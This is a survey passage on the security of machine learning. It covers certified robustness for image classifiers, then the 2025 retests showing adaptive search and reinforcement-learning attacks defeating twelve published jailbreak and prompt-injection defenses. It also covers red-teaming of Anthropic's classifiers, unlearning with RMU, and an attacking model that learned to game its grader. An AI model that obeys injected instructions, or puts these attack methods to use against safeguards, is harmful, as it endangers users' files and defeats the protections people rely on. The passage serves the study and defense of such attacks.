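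For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy under every attack against the size of the permitted change, then draws a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its own curve and this lowest one, and an attack that matches the lowest curve throughout scores 100 percent. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, a self-adjusting form of PGD that is part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9 percent, while another library's version scored 26 percent. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A researcher using the second library could follow every published recommendation about which attack to run and still report a weak defense as strong.

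The lowest curve shows only the best result among the attacks in the benchmark. An attack that scores 100 percent matches the best of the others, but all of them may be missing the same adversarial examples.

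## Randomized smoothing, a defense whose robustness can be proved

A certificate removes that doubt within a stated limit, because it also covers changes that no attack has produced. But certificates are hard to get for large networks. By 2019, exact methods, which determine whether any permitted change alters the answer, had handled only networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and output). Faster methods, which give only a cautious bound, had also not worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

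In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used the network as a component of a second classifier. The second classifier's robustness can be proved for any network, without analyzing the network itself. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed this construction and proved a weaker guarantee for it. Cohen and colleagues named it randomized smoothing and worked out the largest guarantee it can give.

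### From noisy votes to a guaranteed radius

The method starts with any classifier $f$ and an image $x$. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each one, drawing a separate number for every pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It runs $f$ on all the copies and takes a vote. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose under this noise:

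$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The theorem guarantees that $g$ gives the same answer for $x+\delta$ whenever the $L_2$ length of $\delta$ is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

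Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Since 90 percent of draws fall below 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx -1.28$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a lower bound of 0.9 on $p_A$ and an upper bound of 0.1 on $p_B$ give $R\approx 0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter $g$'s answer for that image.

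The theorem holds because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds around $x$ and $x+\delta$ overlap heavily, so $f$ sees nearly the same inputs in both cases and the vote can't change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues asked which $f$ would lose the most votes. With two classes, the worst possible $f$ divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The winning class then keeps a share of

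$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75 percent of the vote, and a change of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50 percent. Any other $f$ with the same $p_A$ loses fewer votes, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate indicates.

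### The chance of error from sampling

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the procedure estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often $f$ outputs that class. A standard formula turns the count into a lower bound $p_A$ that is correct with at least 99.9 percent probability, and the procedure sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$. If $p_A$ isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

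For instance, if $f$ labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "dog", the lower bound is just over 0.90 and the radius is about 0.64, as before. If it labels 90 of only 100 copies "dog", the lower bound falls to about 0.78 and the radius to 0.38.

Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of stating a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, so the expected number of such errors is at most 0.5. These errors come from unlucky noise, so a cleverer attack can't make them more likely, although someone who submits thousands of images will occasionally get a false certificate.

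Sampling also caps the radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap to only $4.3\sigma$. Adding more noise raises it faster, but also makes the object harder for the network to recognize.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. As *LiST* (2026) puts it, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy:

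$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a sample of 500 validation images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They certified 49 percent of the images at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1.0 and 12 percent at radius 3.0, using classifiers that were respectively 67, 57 and 44 percent accurate on unaltered images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so the full set of 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days.

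Most of the later gains came from cleaning up the noisy copies. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, but the theorem allows $f$ to be anything, including a noise-removal model followed by a classifier. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others combined an existing classifier with an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares this method with Multiscale (2024) and its own method, both of which choose the amount of noise separately for each image.

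Another line of work limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If a two-class network's output $f(x)$ can change by at most $K$ per unit of change in the image, its classification stays the same within radius $|f(x)|/K$. This guarantee needs no sampling and has no chance of error, but the limit severely constrains the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters.

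| Classifier, tested on ImageNet | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 41.0% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 2022 method still has the highest score at this radius, but a single noise level works well only at some radii. With $\sigma=0.5$ and the 10,000 copies used in this comparison, the method can't certify robustness beyond a radius of about 1.6, so its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is zero. At that radius, dual smoothing certifies 17 percent and Multiscale 25.2 percent. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the denoising mistakes most likely to make it misclassify images,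 and they claim new best results on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

Smoothing still lowers ordinary accuracy a lot. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the classifier in the 2022 method scores 88.6 percent on ImageNet without smoothing. With smoothing at $\sigma=0.5$, it scores 74.4 percent.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. On a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 picture with standard smoothing, and 23 seconds with their own version. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, by replacing much of the sampling with formulas based on a linear approximation of the network near each image. Its guarantee depends on an additional step that the original proof doesn't need. Classifying an image takes much less computation than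 certifying it. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12 percent of ordinary images. An attacker may also be able to make it abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't ensure an answer.

### Changes outside the radius

These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Attacks are commonly allowed to change every value by up to 8 steps, which can add up to a total length of about 12 on a standard ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and about 1.7 on CIFAR-10. A certificate at radius 1.0 therefore covers only a small part of the changes allowed under that limit.

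Many attacks don't fit this kind of limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes attackers who paste a visible patch into a picture, replace the picture with a generated one, or alter the physical object before anyone photographs it. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly also changes many pixel values without changing what it shows. Researchers have extended smoothing to some of these cases. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists certificates for changes to a limited number of pixels, for rotations and shifts, and for some changes of meaning. But each certificate covers only the kind of change it was designed for, so an attacker can use a different kind.

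In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that such an attacker can even obtain a certificate for the wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack makes a change far larger than the certified radius but hard to notice. It penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, large shifts in overall color, and different changes to the red, green and blue values, so the change looks like a soft pattern of light and shade. The attack also optimizes the average loss over 400 noisy copies, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them to the same wrong class. In one example, the smoothed classifier labeled a black swan a hook and issued a large certificate.

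The less restricted version of the attack fooled the smoothed classifier on every image it had given an answer for. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues say that their false certificates are larger on average than natural ones, but their ImageNet results mostly contradict this. The false radius averaged 0.38 and the natural one 0.61 at $\sigma=0.5$, and 0.64 and 1.04 at $\sigma=1.0$. To save computation, they tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so trying more might produce larger false radii.

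This attack doesn't contradict the theorem. If the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 for the right class and the altered one has 0.65 for a wrong class, the two images must be at least 1.12 apart, because the certified regions can't overlap. The attacker went outside the limit, so by the usual standard this isn't a break. But the attack does show that a large certificate doesn't mean the label is probably correct.

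Cullen, Montague and colleagues make this objection in general terms in *Position* (2025). A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest image that the classifier would label differently. It doesn't show whether the current label is right or whether someone has already tampered with the image. Their example is a useless classifier that ignores its input and always favors the same class with probability 0.75. Every image still gets a certificate, with a radius of about 0.34 at $\sigma=0.5$. Published certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires the true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. They also say that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. They conclude that certification may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". That seems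 too strong for a system whose attackers can make only small changes to correctly classified inputs, but few real attackers are so restricted.

### When a proof meets a real machine

A certificate also depends on the program carrying out the mathematics correctly. Sun and colleagues checked their theorems with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, which greatly reduces the chance of an error in the theory. The code that draws the noise or counts the votes could still have a bug.

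LipNeXt shows how a numerical error can affect a guarantee. Its proof requires certain weight matrices to be exactly orthogonal, meaning they preserve the length of any vector they multiply. To save time, training uses an approximation that introduces small errors. These can build up, so Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reset the matrices to the nearest orthogonal ones after each pass through the data. If each of 32 layers still stretched distances by 0.1 percent, the whole network could stretch them by about 3 percent, and each certified radius would be about 3 percent too large.

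Software verification has had a much more serious failure of this kind. The operating-system kernel seL4 had a proof of confidentiality, but the proof did not rule out the Spectre attack because it did not account for a common way of making processors faster. When a program reaches a branch, the processor predicts which way the program will go and starts working ahead. If the branch depends on a secret, the program's running time can then depend on the secret too.

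The proof covered a model of the system that left out timing, so Spectre didn't reveal a mistake in the proof's logic. The missing rule about timing is hard to add. Böhme explains that forbidding guesses at secret-dependent branches would address Spectre, and stopping secrets from affecting the use of fast memory would address a related attack called Meltdown, but other hardware optimizations could leak secrets in other ways.

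The Shadow Attack exploited smoothing in the same way. In both cases, the proof covered a narrower property than people wanted, and an attacker took advantage of the difference. Both proofs still hold within their assumptions.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing can be applied to a language model whose input consists of numbers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language-model system that detects attacks on computer networks, but only against changes of limited $L_2$ length to numerical measurements of the traffic. In its tests, robustness under attack was always higher than certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. This is only a weak check on the certificates, because the attacks were built against a different model and the two rates use different denominators.

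Noise can also be added to the pictures given to models that take both pictures and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness against recent jailbreak attacks, which get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. The computation required is a severe obstacle, since standard certification can take hundreds of thousands of runs per input and each run may generate a long answer. The paper therefore studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer runs.

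Adding noise to text is a problem. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token such as "dog" cannot be shifted by a small amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls Gaussian noise ill-defined for such inputs and argues that certificates for text need a different formulation.

A defense called SmoothLLM replaces the noise with random changes to characters. It makes $N$ altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and follows the majority. It targets attacks that append a string of odd characters to a forbidden request, on the theory that such strings stop working when a few characters change. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the defense holds, as set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is

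$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, this comes to 99.4 percent. With $\alpha=0.4$, it is only 37 percent.

The guarantee therefore depends on $\alpha$, which SmoothLLM calculates by assuming that the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds in practice. It measured the success rates of two well-known attacks, GCG, which uses gradients to find its strings, and PAIR, which works through the meaning of the prompt. Both rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and fits the resulting bound to data from attacks.

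This is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of a certificate, which is that the defender needs to know only the attack's maximum length. In image smoothing, $p_A$ is a property of the defender's own classifier on a particular image, so the defender can measure it. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends instead on $k$ and $\varepsilon$, which are properties of the attack. Measurements of GCG and PAIR don't limit what a new attack can do, and an attacker who knows about the defense can look for a prompt that still works after many characters have changed.

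Even a certificate that required no assumptions about the attack would need a defined set of permitted changes, and there is no accepted set for open-ended text. The number of characters changed is a poor guide to whether the answer should change, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while translating it into French changes nearly every character and keeps the meaning. An image attack also starts from a correctly labeled photograph, whereas someone attacking a chatbot writes the whole prompt and has no original to stay close to. A guarantee for every prompt within ten edits of a refused request would not cover the same request written from scratch in different words.

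## Twelve defenses of language models retested in 2025

Without a certificate for open-ended text, developers have to judge a language-model defense by the attacks that fail against it. Most such defenses address jailbreaks or prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model is supposed to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in text that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys them. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, because an injected instruction can make an agent delete the user's files or send them to a stranger.

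In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defenses and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 90 percent against most. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break the image defenses, worked on this study with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

### The defenses and the attackers

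Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than at random. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks.

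The last two defenses rely on something the attacker is unlikely to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as containing instructions if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

The study left out defenses in which an agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Against such an agent, injected instructions would have failed in most of the test scenarios, because nothing the agent read could have changed its plan. The study's result therefore doesn't extend to defenses that rule out an attack by design. However, an agent that plans this way can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

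All four kinds of attacker worked in a loop, proposing texts, scoring the results, and building on the best attempts. The gradient attacker adapted the method used on images, but gradients are an unreliable guide to changing words. Nasr and colleagues used this attacker only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote an attack, received the response and its score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. Training then made the model more likely to write text like its high-scoring attempts. The model was also given the section of the defense's paper that explains the method.

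The search attacker kept a pool of earlier attempts and used a language model to rewrite the promising ones, making up to 800 queries per scenario. Finally, more than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The team tested each defense only against the attackers it thought most likely to succeed.

### Results by type of defense

The table shows results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

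| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
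| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The defenses that train the model did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96 percent. AI agents have since broken this defense again. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98 percent of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel's paper had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same attack evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80 percent accuracy.

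Of the four filters, PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defense. Nasr and colleagues say that all four filters substantially reduce usefulness, though PromptGuard lowered Gemini's task completion by only two percentage points.

The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini between 47 and 81 percent of the time, below the headline figure of 90 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they haven't shown it. Spotlighting appears to have cut the rate for this model from 75 to 47 percent, but the team ran the search only once per scenario and says that results vary a lot between runs.

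On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favors the contestants because hundreds of them could try each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why the original tests misled

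Many of the original evaluations reused a fixed list of prompts that had worked on earlier models, which can be a poor test of a defense. The fixed AgentDojo attack, for example, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even without a defense, so any defense added to the model would have had an attack success rate of zero. The search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time against the same undefended model.

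Other evaluations ran an existing automated attack with little computing power. A common choice was the gradient method GCG, which normally takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimize a string of 20 tokens, giving evaluators a reason to stop early. But a tailored attack often needed very little effort. When the search succeeded against Gemini with Spotlighting, it typically took 14 queries, though each query also required a capable language model to write the next attempt. Most of these evaluations lacked an attacker who could see the results and adjust.

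Information about how the defense worked also made the search more successful. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, it raised the success rate from 76 percent to 95 percent.

Training on old attacks has the same weakness as testing on them. For images, adversarial training gave lasting robustness only when it searched for new attacks against the network throughout training. The three language-model defenses that used training were trained on examples made with known attack methods, and the attacker found other attacks.

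In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, a separate team, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), reached a similar result with much smaller models. They used 100 test cases to test eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on one built on Llama3-8B. Their attackers could read the parameters of both the agent and the defense. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense.

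The difference between ordinary and adaptive attacks was clearest on the Llama agent. When the attacks were meant to do direct harm, such as making an unauthorized payment, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 5 percent of the time on average across the defenses, and adaptive ones succeeded 87 percent of the time. One detector caught 61 percent of the ordinary attacks on this agent and 10 percent of the adaptive ones. An attack designed for a particular defense usually worked better against it than attacks designed for the others.

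Both studies tested Protect AI's detector and the trick of repeating the user's request, so together they cover fewer than twenty separate defenses. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and acknowledge that a combination could be stronger. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

### When success is hard to recognize

In a prompt injection test, anyone can check whether the attack worked by looking at what the agent did, such as whether it sent the email the attacker wanted. Jailbreaks are harder to check, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, because the attacker wants a "harmful" answer and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases, while later ones mostly used another language model to judge it.

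Such judges make mistakes in both directions. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. An attacker can also fool the judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that language-model judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Both works are position papers that cite other people's measurements, so they don't establish how often judges err in jailbreak tests. People make mistakes too, since someone without expertise can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

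The problem gets worse when a defense resembles the judge. Suppose 100 attacks would each draw a harmful answer from an undefended model, and the judge labels 80 of these answers harmful. If a developer adds an output filter that works exactly like the judge, the filter blocks those 80 answers and lets the other 20 through. The judge labels all 20 harmless, so the reported attack success rate is zero when the real rate is 20 percent.

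Automated attackers can also exploit a flawed score. In one run against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues let the attacking model choose both the prompt and the text that the prompt had to make the target produce. The attacker soon learned to choose repetitive text, which language models tend to echo anyway, so it scored high without testing the defense. They therefore checked all successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. In the human contest, the grading software sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals.

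This qualifies the idea that an attack's score proves the attack works. One run of the classifier is enough to check an altered image, but checking a jailbreak requires someone to read the answer and know enough to judge it. The attacker still has the easier task, because checking one answer can confirm a success, while a defender has to worry about every harmful answer that the judge passed as harmless.

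### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that security research on language models now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems the field had failed to solve in a decade. A jailbreak can be any text, and because gradient-based search works poorly on text, people often find better attacks than software does. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can be sure that two papers tested the same system.

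Rando and colleagues see no accepted rule for which prompts should count as attacks. For example, if a user types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful by the usual test, but the user has learned nothing new.

They recommend that each paper state whether it demonstrates a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. A loosely defined attack can be valuable in the first kind of paper because the potential harm is obvious. For the second kind, they want narrow, formal problems similar to the pixel limit for images. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers then know that a successful attack exists, so an attack that fails to reveal the key must be too weak. Tests of language models otherwise lack such a check. The check used for images, which is to run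 an attack without limits, doesn't work for language models because current automated attacks on them can fail even without limits.

Rando and colleagues fairly present several good opposing arguments. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks to, say, a prefix of fixed length, but they chose to study real attackers. The real problems do seem more relevant, but that doesn't make progress easier to measure.

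Rando and colleagues argue that even a rule without exceptions, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, is hard to define and test, because an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions. They are responding to the suggestion that such rules may make preventing jailbreaks simpler than classifying images.

Newer models are also harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but say that it concerns average attacks and that most models still give harmful answers under the worst ones. The results from AgentDojo suggest that they concede too little. The same search attack succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75 percent against undefended GPT-5 Mini. It took a median of 13 queries to first succeed against Gemini and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. These figures come from an adaptive attack, and it is easy to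 check whether an injection succeeded. They don't show that research on defenses caused the difference, and a 75 percent success rate for attacks is terrible security. But such differences are measurable, and the title of Rando and colleagues' paper is a stronger claim than the one in its text, where they warn that the next decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

Finally, making failure less likely may be enough. Companies surround their models with filters and monitoring, and Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users. But they object that such systems are complicated and partly secret, so outsiders can't test them rigorously.

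Schwinn and colleagues also worry that many researchers will lack the money or incentive to test defenses of language models. Over the previous decade, independent researchers broke more than 50 image defenses from leading venues, but attacks on language models cost much more and work less well. A defense could then keep its published score because nobody tried to break it.

The two retests of 2025 only partly support this. Researchers at the leading AI companies did much of the larger one, but Zhan and colleagues were able to do theirs at two universities by using models with seven or eight billion parameters. Outsiders can evidently still test an idea on a small model, but they usually need a company's cooperation to test its complete system.

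### Red-teaming hours as evidence

Anthropic has tried to get around this by paying outsiders to attack its system, a practice known as red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which puts one filter on what users send to a model and another on what the model writes. Both filters are language models trained on examples that other models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

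The team claimed protection only against universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build something like a chemical weapon. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the team required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got answers to more than six.

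Participants extracted some harmful information, but under the narrow definition this did not count against the claim. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. Sharma and colleagues also excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Excluding it is fair for a claim about the filters, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

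The tested prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, reports that an improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests and used 23.7 percent more computation. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. Some of these attempts specifically targeted the filters, but the set was fixed, so this test has the same weakness as the original tests of the twelve defenses.

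Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The company announced $30,000 in prizes on the third day and eventually paid $55,000.

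The public test took roughly as many hours as the private one and had the opposite result, so the number of hours alone is weak evidence of robustness. The two results could also reflect the same success rate. With no successes among 183 people in the private test, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate for similar people is about 1.6 percent. One success among 339 people in the public test is a rate of 0.3 percent. If that had been the true rate in the private test, there would still have been a 58 percent chance that all 183 participants failed. This calculation treats participants as interchangeable and ignores the differences between the tests, but it shows that the private result was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. A single success can also be enough for everyone else to get past the defense if the person who finds the jailbreak shares it.

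The public test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated judge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The judge did not grade about 1 percent of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions.

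In other ways, real attackers have it easier, because they have more than a week and can keep their findings secret. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the system for security reasons, so participants didn't have the full knowledge that an adaptive attack assumes.

The paper's central claim is that no red teamer found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. This remained true after the public test because it describes what a particular group found in a particular period. The paper also concludes that defending against universal jailbreaks in practical use is "tractable". That conclusion requires a further argument that finding a jailbreak takes attackers so much effort that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hours provide some evidence for this, but only if future attackers are about as skilled and motivated as the participants.

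Specialist organizations also attacked the system. Anthropic credits the AI security companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute with testing other prototypes of the first version. For the next version, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, the research organization FAR.AI, and testers supported by the bug-bounty company HackerOne in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

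## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and recovering it by fine-tuning

Filters and refusal training leave dangerous knowledge inside a language model, so anyone who gets past them can still reach it. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge so that a jailbroken model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU lowered several models' scores on this test to near the level of random guessing. Within months, other researchers restored most of the lost score in one of these models by fine-tuning it on ten harmless pieces of text.

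### The WMDP test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. Questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous to publish, so the WMDP questions cover knowledge that leads up to this, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help, because it would also have to combine the facts into a workable plan.

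Li and colleagues checked this indirect approach with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. A model therefore can't lower its score by refusing to answer, and one that knows nothing should get about 25 percent.

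### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. RMU retrains the model so that the activations at one fairly early layer become useless whenever the text is about a hazardous topic.

Let $M_0(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ in the original model, and $M(t)$ those in the model being retrained. RMU picks a random direction $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts the weights to minimize

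$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{forget}}\,\|M(t)-c\,u\|^2\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{retain}}\,\|M(t)-M_0(t)\|^2 .$$

The first term pushes the activations for every token of the hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, $c\,u$. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. The hazardous text, or forget set, came from biology papers and GitHub documents, and the ordinary text, or retain set, came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7.

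An earlier version steered the activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference. The method worked because it made the activations too large for later layers to process. The formula therefore trains the model to produce noise wherever it recognizes a hazardous topic, without requiring it to lose any facts. Any facts stored in the other layers stay there.

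### The original results

The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a general exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

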